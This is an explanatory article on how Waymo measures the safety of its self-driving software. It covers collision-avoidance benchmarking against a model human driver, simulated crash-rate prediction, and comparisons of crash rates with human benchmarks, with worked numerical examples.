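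In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022), NIEON starts braking after the response time. Its deceleration builds up at 30 m/s³ until it reaches 8.3 m/s², which takes a little under 0.3 seconds. The simulator tries braking in a straight line, while swerving left, and while swerving right. It rejects swerves that would leave the road or hit a fixed object, and counts the best remaining outcome as NIEON's result.

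A real driver has to choose without knowing how each option will turn out. Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of this uncertainty in *Looking for an out*. They put 64 people in a driving simulator, where an oncoming car unexpectedly entered their lane. The car's path left 42 drivers a clear escape route, and 39 of them avoided a crash. For the other 22, its path was ambiguous, and 19 crashed, even though they could have escaped by steering towards the centre of the road without braking.

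Because NIEON's result is the best of three outcomes, this uncertainty doesn't affect it, which generally makes NIEON a tougher standard. It isn't tougher in every case, because NIEON always brakes when it swerves, and all three drivers who avoided the collision in the ambiguous version steered without braking.

### A pedestrian 25 metres ahead

A hypothetical example shows why fractions of a second matter. A car is travelling at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 25 metres ahead and freezes. With NIEON's braking, the car needs 12.7 metres to stop, plus 1.34 metres for every tenth of a second before the brakes act.

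| Response time | Distance covered before braking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 seconds | 12.1 metres | Stops 0.3 metres short |
| 1.1 seconds | 14.8 metres | Hits the pedestrian at 14 mph |
| 1.3 seconds | 17.4 metres | Hits the pedestrian at 21 mph |
| 1.5 seconds | 20.1 metres | Hits the pedestrian at 25 mph |

With a response time of 1.3 seconds, the car has 7.6 metres left when it starts to brake. It travels 3.6 metres while the brakes build up to full force, and its speed drops to 12.3 metres per second. Full braking over the last 4 metres brings the speed down to √(12.3² − 2 × 8.3 × 4), which is 9.2 metres per second or 21 mph.

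The first 0.2 seconds of extra delay turn a stop with no contact into a 14 mph impact, because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres, so one that brakes slightly late can still be moving quickly when it reaches the pedestrian. For comparison, Roy-Singh and colleagues put any pedestrian impact above 15 mph in their most severe category, which corresponds roughly to at least a 10% chance of serious injury.

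Slowing down before the van would help even more. At 25 mph, the car could take 1.4 seconds to respond and still stop in time. But the comparison with NIEON doesn't reward slowing down early, because NIEON takes over at whatever speed the Waymo car was already going. That keeps the test focused on reactions. But if the car approaches the van too fast, NIEON does too, and both may hit the pedestrian without the car doing worse than NIEON in the comparison.

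### Scoring and the pass mark

Waymo counts two kinds of bad outcome. The first is any collision, except one that affects only the rear of the Waymo car or happens while it is stationary. The second is a serious injury event, for which Waymo uses the speed and angle of impact to estimate the chance that someone suffers an injury of level 3 or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. A collision counts as a serious injury event when that chance reaches:

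- 5% in a crash between vehicles
- 1.5% for a child pedestrian
- 10% for any other pedestrian, a cyclist or a motorcyclist

The lower threshold for children reflects their greater risk of injury, which the standard pedestrian injury curves do not capture separately.

To pass, the Waymo car must do at least as well as NIEON on both counts in every safety group, and also across all vehicle conflicts and across all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. It doesn't have to match NIEON in every scenario. If NIEON has 20 collisions in a group of 300, for example, the Waymo car may also have 20, including some in scenarios where NIEON avoids a collision. Waymo considers it impractical to demand more, partly because NIEON gets the best of three manoeuvres. The grouping prevents good results with turning cars from making up for bad ones with pedestrians, but the car can still pass with a weakness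 confined to a few scenarios within a group.

The software for San Francisco and downtown Phoenix passed. Waymo did not publish the scores for each group, but it did report that the new release had more collisions than the previous one in a group with pedestrians crossing the road. The older software had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new software braked earlier and harder. That change also altered when NIEON began to react, so the difference in collisions between the car and NIEON grew by only one. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and required no further changes.

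That may well have been the right decision, since a close pass leaves little room for error. It also shows a weakness in using NIEON as the standard. Because the car's own driving up to the conflict sets the model's starting point, a software change can change the benchmark as well as the result, and a reviewer who saw only the comparison could miss an increase in collisions.

The score also covers only the first conflict. If the car brakes hard for a pedestrian, the programme does not estimate the risk that another vehicle then runs into it. Estimating that risk would require a model of how the following driver reacts, and the same difficulty arises when the car initiates the conflict.

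### Fatal crashes in Chandler

Separately from the test programme, Waymo's researchers simulated its software in real fatal crashes. Their 2021 study, by Scanlon and colleagues, started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing who wanted the reconstructions or why. The researchers then excluded vehicles unlike Waymo's and roads its service didn't cover, such as those with speed limits above 45 mph.

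This left 72 crashes. In each one, the researchers replaced a human driver with the simulated Waymo system. They replaced initiators and responders in separate runs, which gave 91 simulations.

The Waymo system avoided all 52 crashes when it was simulated in the initiator's role. Many of the original drivers had done things that the software is designed never to do. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) shows one such case, in which the original driver ran a red light and the simulated car stopped. Avoiding all 52 crashes is therefore good evidence that the system would not repeat those human mistakes, but it provides little information about mistakes the system might make itself.

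As the responder, the system avoided 32 of 39 crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury in another four. In the remaining three, another vehicle hit it from behind and the outcome was much the same as in the original crash.

The 2022 study by Scanlon and colleagues added NIEON to the same simulations. Excluding the three rear-end crashes left 36 responder cases. The Waymo system had avoided 20 of these through ordinary careful driving, before any emergency arose. The study compared the two in the other 16, where the Waymo system had needed to brake or swerve urgently.

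| Result in the 16 conflicts | Waymo system | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes avoided | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Avoided at intersections | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Avoided with pedestrians, cyclists or head-on traffic | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The whole difference in crashes avoided comes from two crashes at intersections, which is too few to establish a general advantage. The injury results are more consistent. In all six cases where the Waymo system, NIEON or both still crashed, the Waymo system had the lower injury risk, mainly because it responded sooner. Each of these cases involved a vehicle turning left across the other's path. In three of them, NIEON had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact.

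Some of the simplifications could have helped both drivers. The reconstructions mostly left out surrounding traffic, so a swerve into the next lane carried little risk. The researchers also used a single version of each crash, although the records were often incomplete.

These results are for software that is now several years old, in a suburban service area without freeways. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, which SAE International published in April 2026, reports the 2022 figures, so it is not a test of Waymo's current software. The more recent research by Johnson and colleagues improves the understanding of human drivers but provides no new score for Waymo's system.

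### Conflicts missing from the list

A pass is useful evidence about rare emergencies that resemble the ones in the test set. If the software brakes in time for hundreds of simulated pedestrians who step out from behind vans, it will probably do so for many real ones. A pass is weaker evidence about conflicts that the engineers never thought of.

Before the San Francisco and Phoenix launch, Waymo staff reviewed 419 collisions from counterfactual simulations of road tests in which the test driver had taken over. Another road user had started the conflict in every case. The existing scenarios did not cover 106 of the collisions (25%), and 46 of those 106 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unusual ways.

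Waymo concludes that its set already covered most conflicts, and it added scenarios to fill the gaps. The missing quarter is still a large share for a programme that had been running for about six years. The events were not a random sample of traffic, so the share of all emergencies missing from the set could differ. The paper reports no second review, which would have shown whether the share fell after the additions.

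### The choice of model driver

The result also depends on which human the model represents. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) examines the model drivers that UN rules provide as a standard of competent and careful driving. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review that draws partly on their work, reports that a model with a fixed reaction time started braking later than human drivers did in real near misses. A car could outperform such a model and still react more slowly than the human drivers around it.

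NIEON avoids that fault because its response time changes with the situation. But Waymo can still make the model faster or slower by changing the constant in the formula, which was 0.63 seconds in the rear-end study. It uses a slower NIEON for conflicts with vehicles than for those with pedestrians and cyclists, who are more easily hurt. This priority is reasonable, but Waymo does not publish either value, so outsiders know that the car matched an attentive driver but not how quickly that driver responded.

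Human judgement also affects the timing, because people have to mark when each situation becomes surprising. In the rear-end study, two people marked each video and only had to discuss disagreements of 0.3 seconds or more. Under the formula, starting the clock 0.2 seconds later delays NIEON's braking by about 0.1 seconds, because the ramp-up is shorter. In the van example, a 0.1-second delay turns a narrow miss into a 9 mph impact. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) develops machine-learned measures of surprise that could make the marking more consistent.

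### Practising for the test

Waymo chooses the scenarios, sets the speed of the model driver, runs the simulator and decides what to publish. Its engineers also use the collision avoidance scenarios every day during development. Reusing the same tests makes it easy to see whether a new version has got worse, but engineers can also tune the software, even unintentionally, to situations that will reappear in the final evaluation. In their 2021 study, Scanlon and colleagues similarly warn that judging the system only by the Chandler crashes would risk overfitting its design to them.

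A set of scenarios that developers never see would reduce this problem, especially if an outside body chose them. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* describes no such set. The simulations of ordinary driving help somewhat, because they can expose failures that the fixed scenarios miss.

Conflicts in the taxi service provide another check, since Waymo does not choose what other road users do. For each conflict, engineers could record whether the test set already contained a similar one and whether the car did as well as NIEON would have. Scanlon and colleagues (2022) suggest using a model driver this way to judge real incidents, including those involving automated cars already in service. The check could include near misses as well as crashes.

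## Predicting crash rates before deployment

The collision avoidance score does not translate into a crash rate, so before new software carries passengers without an operator, the Safety Board needs a separate prediction of the software's collisions per million miles.

Waymo predicts crash rates by simulating the deployment. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* describes two methods. In the first, the new software drives through recordings of past trips in simulation. In the second, it drives real cars on public roads with a trained operator on board, and engineers simulate only what would have happened if the operator had not taken over.

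### Replaying old drives with new software

A driving log records what the car's sensors detected and how everyone nearby moved. Engineers place a simulated car at the start of a logged stretch and let the new software choose its path. The simulator then checks whether that path would have led to a collision.

This method requires few enough resources that individual developers can use it, and in 2020 Waymo's simulations already covered millions of miles a day. But the result is a meaningful crash rate only if the logs represent ordinary driving in the planned service area. A set of difficult moments would produce many collisions but no meaningful mileage to divide them by.

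The bigger problem is that recorded traffic can't react to the simulated car. Suppose the old software passed a parked van at 30 mph and the new software slows to 20. The recorded car behind stays at 30 and hits the simulated car, although a real driver would probably have braked. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares this kind of test to stepping into a video replay and calls it insufficient. Waymo therefore uses closed-loop simulation, in which other road users respond to what the car does.

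Another problem with long replays is that a simulated car soon leaves the recorded traffic behind if it takes a different route or drives at a different speed. Most simulators cover recorded events of less than ten seconds, according to *SceneDiffuser++* (Tan, Lambert and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Waymo and the University of Texas at Austin. In a longer replay, the car may end up on an empty street or reach traffic lights that were not recorded. An empty street has no one to hit, so this error could make the software look safer than it is.

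### Simulating what happens after a takeover

Supervised driving avoids most of these problems, because the software under test controls a real car in real traffic until the operator intervenes. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how Waymo then works out what would have happened without the takeover:

1. The simulator starts from the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration at the takeover. It runs the driving software on the recorded sensor data to find the path the car would have taken.
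2. It compares this path with the recorded paths of the other road users.
3. If two paths overlap, a model of human behaviour replaces the other person's recorded movements with a predicted reaction.
4. If the two still touch, analysts count a simulated contact and estimate its severity.

For example, the car might slow for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again. In the simulation the car keeps slowing, and the recorded car behind drives into it. Step 3 gives the driver behind a chance to brake.

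More than 99.9% of takeovers lead to no simulated contact, and only a tiny fraction happen for safety reasons. The simulations also need to cover only a few seconds, and human reactions are easier to predict over such a short time.

However, step 3 can miss collisions because it uses the reaction model only when the simulated path overlaps the other person's recorded path. If an operator swerves and a cyclist stops in alarm, the cyclist's recorded path may never cross the simulated one, even though the cyclist might have kept going had the operator done nothing. The procedure can therefore remove false collisions more readily than it can find missing ones. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge more generally that some simulated contacts might not have happened, and that some events without a simulated contact might have ended in a crash if the other person had been distracted.

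### Modelling other people's reactions

The reaction models represent the people around the Waymo car. Like NIEON, they assume that people respond when events contradict their expectations. Waymo has separate models for heavy trucks, pedestrians and cyclists, and for different triggers, such as a car braking ahead or someone emerging from behind an obstruction. Each model simulates a response time, then braking or swerving within the limits of what a person can do. Waymo calibrated the models on recordings of real collisions and near-collisions.

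For the 2020 results, the models gave one fixed response to each situation. Waymo also uses probabilistic models, which give a range of responses, but Schwall and colleagues chose the fixed version for simplicity and transparency.

Some cases still need human judgement. One night in Phoenix, a driver on the wrong side of the road came towards a Waymo car, and the operator took over. In the simulation, the Waymo car stopped in its lane and the other car hit it at 29 mph. That result depends on the analysts' assumption that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. If they had modelled an alert driver, the simulation might not have ended in a crash.

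### The Phoenix results as a rate

The Phoenix data cover about 6.1 million miles, of which only 65,000 were driverless. For each takeover, Schwall and colleagues simulated the software version that had been driving at the time. Newer software would probably have done better, but its developers had already learned from those takeovers, so testing it on them would have been misleading.

The 47 contacts amount to 7.7 per million miles. The severity classes come from ISO 26262, where S0 means no expected injury and S1 means at least a 10% chance of a minor injury.

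| Severity | Actual | Simulated | Total per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | 14 | 16 | 4.9 |
| S1, no airbag deployment | 1 | 8 | 1.5 |
| S1, airbag deployment in any vehicle | 3 | 5 | 1.3 |
| S2 and S3 (more serious injuries) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Simulation supplies about half of the S0 contacts but 13 of the 17 S1 contacts. The most severe event in the data, a collision with a car turning left across the Waymo car's path, was also simulated. So the part of the estimate that matters most for injuries depends most on the models.

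The operators also changed which types of crash appear in the real record, so real contacts alone would make being rear-ended look like the software's main problem. Operators could do little to avoid being hit from behind, and 14 of the 16 rear-end collisions were real, while 14 of the 15 collisions with crossing or turning vehicles were simulated.

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of a low rate, because with no events in 6.1 million miles, the true rate could still be as high as 0.49 per million miles (3 ÷ 6.1) at 95% confidence. Schwall and colleagues say this mileage is enough to detect moderate or large differences in S0 and S1 rates, but not to draw conclusions about S2 and S3.

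### When the reaction model is wrong

The predicted crash rate can depend heavily on the model. Suppose a supervised fleet drives 10 million miles and has 20 real contacts. In another 100 cases, the operator takes over just as the software is about to brake hard with a car following behind.

If both cars start at the same speed and brake equally hard, they collide when the following driver's response time is longer than the headway, which is the gap between the cars divided by their speed. At a headway of 1.1 seconds, a driver who responds in 1.0 seconds stops just in time, while one who responds in 1.2 seconds hits the car in front.

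Suppose that 5 of the 100 drivers were following less than 0.8 seconds behind, 10 less than 1.0, 18 less than 1.2 and 42 less than 1.6. The predicted rate then depends on the response time in the model:

| Modelled response time | Simulated contacts | Total contacts | Rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 seconds | 5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 1.0 seconds | 10 | 30 | 3.0 |
| 1.2 seconds | 18 | 38 | 3.8 |
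| 1.6 seconds | 42 | 62 | 6.2 |

If the human benchmark is 3.5, the same software passes with an assumed response time of 1.0 seconds and fails with 1.2 seconds.

A crash-rate prediction needs to account for the spread of drivers' response times as well as the average. If every driver responds in 1.2 seconds, the expected number of simulated contacts is 18. If half respond in 0.8 seconds (5 contacts) and half in 1.6 seconds (42 contacts), the average response time is the same, but the expected number rises to 23.5 because the slow drivers add more contacts than the quick ones prevent. This is a good reason to use probabilistic models when estimating a rate, even though a single response is easier to explain.

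The Phoenix estimate is less sensitive than this example because its simulated contacts involve many kinds of conflict, and a single error would not affect them all. Still, if the number of simulated contacts were 20% too low, correcting it would raise the total rate by about 15% and the S1 rate by about 19%.

### From a contact to an injury

A simulation gives the speeds and angle of a crash, but not the injuries it would cause. To estimate those, analysts first calculate delta-V, the change in each vehicle's velocity during the crash. Delta-V predicts injury better than speed alone because it accounts for the masses of both vehicles.

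In the wrong-way crash, the other car hit a stationary Waymo minivan at 29 mph. If the minivan weighs 2,500 kg, the other car weighs 2,000 kg and they move together after the impact, the minivan's velocity changes by 29 × 2,000 ÷ 4,500, or about 13 mph, and the other car's by 16 mph. Schwall and colleagues expect front airbags to deploy at a velocity change of about 10 mph, which is consistent with their classification of the event. Waymo's more detailed collision models also account for rebound and angled impacts.

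An injury risk model then converts delta-V and the direction of the force into a probability of injury. Older models usually covered one type of impact, such as frontal crashes. Waymo's researchers have since used a statistical model that covers impacts from every direction. It is based on US crash investigations from 2001 to 2019 and estimates the chance that an adult occupant suffers an injury of level 3 or higher, or level 5 or higher, on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. The risk also depends on the occupants, and analysts have to make assumptions about those in the other car because a simulation cannot determine who they would have been.

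That model leaves out rollovers and people outside cars. In *A mechanistic approach to modeling omnidirectional motorcyclist injury risk*, Schubert, Campolettano and colleagues developed a separate model for motorcyclists hit by passenger vehicles from any direction. Motorcyclists made up 15% of US traffic deaths in 2022, so a rate that covered only car occupants would omit a large share of the risk.

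Analysts can add up the injury probabilities for all contacts to get the expected number of injuries. Ten contacts, each with a 5% chance of serious injury, add up to 0.5 expected serious injuries. Over five million miles, that is a rate of 0.1 per million miles. The estimate can miss harm from later impacts in the same event. Schwall and colleagues modelled only the first collision in each event, but found that a later impact was more severe than the first in about 5% of fatal vehicle-to-vehicle collisions on comparable roads.

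Waymo can also learn about injury risk from near misses. Favaro and colleagues mention a metric called maximum injury potential, which Waymo can use to find minor events that might have ended badly. At each instant of an event, a computer projects the paths of both road users up to 1.5 seconds ahead. It first assumes that both continue as they are, then that one of them slightly changes speed or steering. Whenever the projected road users collide, it calculates the injury risk, and the highest value becomes the event's score.

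In one set of simulated left turns, a car that braked just short of oncoming traffic scored almost the same on the metric as one that was hit. Engineers can therefore use the metric to decide which near misses to study first. It doesn't estimate how often such turns end in a crash, so it can't replace the reaction models used to predict crash rates.

### Checking the simulator on the track

Waymo checks the simulation's physics on its closed course. Engineers give the real and simulated cars the same braking commands and compare the results. A small error can matter. From 30 mph, a simulated car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 11.2 metres. If the real brakes manage only 7.5 m/s², the real car needs 12.0 metres and hits an obstacle 11.2 metres away at about 7 mph, where the simulator would have reported no contact.

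The 2020 methods paper mentions this check in a footnote, as part of an "ongoing simulation credibility process", but gives no results or permitted margin of error. It also says Waymo uses road driving to validate the simulator.

Track tests are a strong check on brakes, tyres and steering because engineers can repeat them and measure the outcome. Engineers can't use them to check whether the simulated drivers behind the car react like real ones, because test drivers on a track expect something to happen. For the predicted crash rate, the reactions of simulated drivers are probably harder to check than brakes, tyres and steering.

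### Learned simulators

Since 2025, much of the work on driving simulation has focused on world models, which are neural networks that generate how a scene develops in response to the car's actions. One example, SceneDiffuser++, learns from 9.1-second clips but can simulate a whole trip, adding and removing road users and changing the traffic lights along the way. Tan and colleagues list estimating safety rates before a release among its possible uses.

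They also point out a weakness in its predecessor, which used a single model to generate the movements of the automated car and all other road users. The road users could then "collude", for instance when one driver made room for another's manoeuvre without being able to foresee it. A simulator with that fault would produce too few crashes, even though its traffic looked natural.

In February 2026, Waymo introduced a world model built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive 3D environments (Waymo, 2026). Waymo's model generates both camera and lidar data, and can simulate how a recorded drive would have looked from a route the car never took. Waymo says the model keeps "good realism and consistency" where older methods, which reconstruct a scene from recordings, break down. The announcement gives many examples, including a tornado and an elephant, but doesn't report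 any measurement of the model's error. Such scenes can reveal weaknesses in the driving software, but to include them in a crash rate, Waymo would also need to know how often they happen.

Outside research shows how hard realism is to measure. Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Simulation*, examined the scoring system of a Waymo contest for simulated road users. They question whether a score designed for traffic simulators also suits world models used as training environments for driving software, and propose new measures of how the models handle road users they do not control. *WAM-Sim0.1* (2026) had 15 experts compare generated driving scenes in 60 scenarios, and tracked how quality declines over longer simulations. Those are useful tests of whether a scene looks right, but a scene that looks right to an expert can still have drivers who brake 0.2 seconds too early,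 which was enough to turn a fail into a pass in the earlier example.

Training data also limit learned simulators. *ReSim* (2025) notes that it is infeasible to collect diverse hazardous driving data in the real world, so these simulators have the fewest real examples of the situations that matter most for predicting a crash rate.

According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the driving software, the simulator and the Critic, an AI system that flags poor driving, all derive from one foundation model. Waymo warns in a 2026 post on its AI lessons that without a good Critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework", but a shared foundation could leave some of that risk in place. If the foundation model underestimated how often people step out from behind vans, the car might pass vans too fast, the simulator might generate too few such pedestrians,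 and the Critic might not flag the mistake. Waymo has published no evidence on whether this happens. Real collisions are a particularly valuable check because they do not depend on the model.

### How the evidence changes as the fleet grows

Before a company has any driverless cars in service, it has to predict their crash rate from supervised road testing and simulation. As driverless miles accumulate, the prediction relies more on the driverless record of earlier software. Favaro and colleagues illustrate this trend with a diagram but do not specify how much weight each source receives.

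Driverless operation made up about 1% of the Phoenix data in 2020, but by the end of 2025 Waymo had driven 170.7 million rider-only miles. Waymo now says no amount of simulation or supervised driving can replicate what the car encounters when it drives fully on its own.

With a large driverless record, engineers also need the simulator only to estimate how new software changes the crash rate, rather than the whole rate. Suppose the previous release had 100 contacts in 50 million driverless miles, or 2.0 per million. Engineers replay those miles in simulation with the new software, which avoids 15 of the contacts and causes 5 new ones, for a predicted rate of 1.8. If the software would actually avoid 10 and cause 10, the true rate is 2.0. That error could hide the release's lack of improvement, but it moves the estimate much less than the change in response time did in the earlier example.

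New crashes are harder to find than avoided ones. Engineers know where the old software crashed and can examine each case closely, but to find new crashes they have to search millions of uneventful miles. The prediction for those miles again depends on how simulated people respond to unfamiliar behaviour.

A long driverless record on city streets is good evidence about the safety of a modest update on the same streets, but much weaker evidence about a first snowy winter or a first freeway service. For those, Waymo has to rely again on supervised miles and simulated contacts, as it did in Phoenix in 2020.

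## Measuring crash rates after deployment

Once a release is in service, Waymo can count real crashes instead of predicting them, and divide the count by the miles driven to get a crash rate. That rate means little without a human crash rate to compare it with, and human drivers' crashes are recorded very differently. Most of the work in Waymo's published comparison goes into making the two rates comparable.

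### From a collision to a federal report

In the release notes for its crash statistics, Waymo (2025) describes a collision that shows how an event on the road ends up in the published rate. A minibike rider lost control and fell off in the next lane, a short distance ahead of a Waymo car. The riderless minibike tumbled into the car's lane and the two collided. The rider had minor injuries from the fall.

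The car's sensors detect contacts like this one, and Waymo then has to report the crash to NHTSA under the Standing General Order (SGO). Since July 2021, this order has required developers of automated driving systems to report all crashes that meet certain criteria, and NHTSA publishes the reports (Kusano et al., 2023, *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles*). The minibike crash became report 30270-4768, which has a written account of the event and separate fields for details such as airbags and the worst injury.

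For its first four years, the order covered crashes with even trivial damage. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' velocities changed by less than 1 mph. An amendment in June 2025 introduced a $1,000 damage threshold for crashes without injuries, but Waymo must still report a crash below the threshold if it involves only one vehicle or if the automated car hits something. Waymo must therefore report a light bump when its car hits another vehicle, but not always when another vehicle hits its car. No human crash database uses these rules, so Waymo has stopped comparing rates of minor property damage.

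### Sorting crashes by outcome

Waymo's main comparison uses three outcomes that both sides record fairly well. A single crash can belong to all three.

| Outcome | When a Waymo crash counts | When a human crash counts |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | The SGO report mentions an injury to anyone, however slight | Police recorded an injury; Waymo adds a correction for unreported crashes |
| Airbag deployment | An airbag opened in any vehicle involved | The same, from police records, with no correction |
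| Serious injury or worse | A police report lists someone as killed or incapacitated | The same, with no correction |

The injury field for the minibike crash read "No Injuries Reported" because the collision itself had not hurt the rider, so Waymo originally left the crash out of its injury count. Waymo added it in October 2024 because a police database would count any injury in the same sequence of events. It also added four earlier crashes in which someone had reported an injury of unknown severity. Waymo credits two outside readers, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, with prompting some of the changes in that release, which is a good reason to publish the report number of every crash.

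The serious-injury count has a weakness that the other two lack. According to its statistics page, Waymo requests a police report only when the SGO report lists the worst injury as serious or fatal, and counts the crash only if the police report also does. If Waymo recorded an injury as moderate and the police called it incapacitating, the count would miss the crash, while the human benchmark would include an equivalent one. Waymo also marks a case as "unknown" when it can't get the police report in time.

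### Crashes the comparison leaves out

Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed. Suppose a Waymo car brakes suddenly and a cyclist swerves around it into a parked van. Waymo may have to report this crash under the SGO, but doesn't count it in its published rate. Police databases also leave out vehicles that made no contact, so the exclusion keeps Waymo's rate consistent with the human benchmark, but both omit this kind of harm. Waymo also excludes crashes into its legally parked cars.

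The mileage for the five areas in Waymo's statistics adds up to the full 271.3 million, so the total also leaves out the driverless service in Houston and Dallas. Waymo reports on its blog that this service has carried passengers since February 2026.

The human benchmark excludes freeways, but Waymo's FAQ doesn't specify whether Waymo also removes freeway miles and crashes from its own data. One FAQ answer says Waymo focuses on surface streets because it has driven few freeway miles. Another describes the analysis as including all crashes in driverless operation, which might mean that Waymo keeps freeway miles and crashes in. The September 2025 release notes don't mention freeways. The files they describe give mileage by city and by map squares of about half a square mile, but not by road type, so an outsider couldn't subtract the freeway miles.

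Whether the data include freeway miles matters because freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them would make Waymo look safer against a surface-street benchmark. The effect so far is probably small. If 10% of the miles were on freeways and no injury crashes happened there, Waymo's injury crash rate on surface streets would be about 0.75 per million miles instead of 0.67, and the reduction would be 80% instead of 82%. The discrepancy would grow as the freeway service expands, but a sentence in the release notes would clarify whether those miles are included.

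### Building the human benchmark

Waymo starts with state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of the miles people drive. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* describes how Waymo's researchers match this data to Waymo's own driving by including only passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where Waymo operates.

The human benchmarks count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles that year, so the rate was 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. The second figure is the right one to compare with a taxi fleet. National mileage includes the miles of both drivers in a two-car collision, so both vehicles need to be counted, whereas the fleet's mileage includes only the Waymo car when it collides with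 a human driver. Using the lower figure would make Waymo look much worse than it is.

Waymo next corrects the human benchmark for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo divides the human injury crash rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Waymo acknowledges that this national estimate may not fit every city and that its confidence intervals do not account for the estimate's uncertainty. It does not correct the benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries, so those are probably a little too low.

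Finally, Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive. Taxi passengers want to go to busy places, and busy places have more crashes. The adjusted benchmark is a weighted average:

benchmark = sum over all areas of (share of Waymo's miles in the area × human crash rate in the area)

Waymo adjusts its human crash benchmarks to reflect where its cars drive. In a hypothetical city, human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If people drive 20% of their miles downtown, the citywide rate is 2.8. If Waymo drives half of its miles downtown, its benchmark is 4.0. When Waymo introduced this adjustment in October 2024, the benchmarks rose by 18% for airbag deployments and 29% for injury crashes.

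Adjusting the benchmark for location is reasonable because a driver who spends all day downtown faces more danger per mile. The adjustment doesn't account for time of day, since the mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so a fleet that often drives then would be compared with a benchmark that is too low.

The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It therefore measures how Waymo compares with existing traffic, which is an easier test than comparison with the attentive model driver in the collision avoidance programme. Waymo says it can't build a benchmark for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Including older cars in the benchmark appears to affect the comparison less. In an insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo, the fleet had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than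 drivers of the newest cars.

### Rates and intervals

For N crashes in M million miles, the calculation is short:

rate = N ÷ M

percentage change = (Waymo rate ÷ benchmark rate − 1) × 100

A fleet could have a few crashes more or fewer by luck, so Waymo also calculates a 95% confidence interval. It treats the crash count as a Poisson variable, the usual model for independent events that occur at some average rate. The exact limits for the rate are:

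lower limit = χ²(0.025; 2N) ÷ 2M

upper limit = χ²(0.975; 2N + 2) ÷ 2M

Here χ²(p; k) is the value that a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom stays below with probability p. The upper limit is the crash rate at which a fleet would have a 2.5% chance of N crashes or fewer, and the lower limit is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of N or more.

For the percentage change, Waymo uses a related method that also accounts for random variation in the human crash count. This makes almost no difference when the human data cover billions of miles. In Waymo's example of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, the interval hardly changes once the human population has driven more than 100 million miles. The intervals below therefore treat the human benchmark as exact.

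### The figures through June 2026

The page gives overall rates and percentages, from which the crash counts follow.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo rate per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
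| Serious injury or worse | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

Waymo reports 94.82% fewer serious-injury crashes than expected, a reduction of 55 crashes. Three is the only whole number of actual crashes that fits both figures. The city figures match this count, with one crash in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none elsewhere. Waymo's downloadable crash list has a true-or-false column for this outcome, so readers can look up the individual crashes.

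With N = 3, the formulas give limits of 0.62 and 8.77 crashes, or 0.002 and 0.032 per million miles. Compared with the 58 expected crashes, those limits correspond to a reduction of 85% to 99%. That is a strong result for so few events, but it is sensitive to individual cases. If three more crashes were added to the count, for example because police reports arrived late, the reduction would fall to 90% and the lower end of the interval to about 77%. The estimate has been stable so far. Waymo reported a 92% reduction over 170 million miles in its March 2026 update and 94% over 220 million in its June update.

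The injury result is based on many more crashes, so chance is a minor concern and the benchmark matters more. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be 2.56 and the reduction 74%. Removing the location adjustment too, using its 2024 size, would still leave a reduction of about 66%.

San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but almost 500 of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo estimates it has avoided. The city's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.49 in Los Angeles and 1.95 in Phoenix. In September 2026, Waymo described the data as "unequivocal" evidence that at least 841 people had escaped injury. The data clearly show a reduction in injury crashes, but the estimate of 841 would change by hundreds with a different benchmark for San Francisco.

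### The RAVE checklist

Researchers have to make many such choices, and a company could pick the ones that favour it. The Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist is the main reporting standard meant to prevent this. As *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) summarizes the checklist, a study should align its crash outcomes with its mileage measures and account for geography, road type, operating conditions and the operational design domain.

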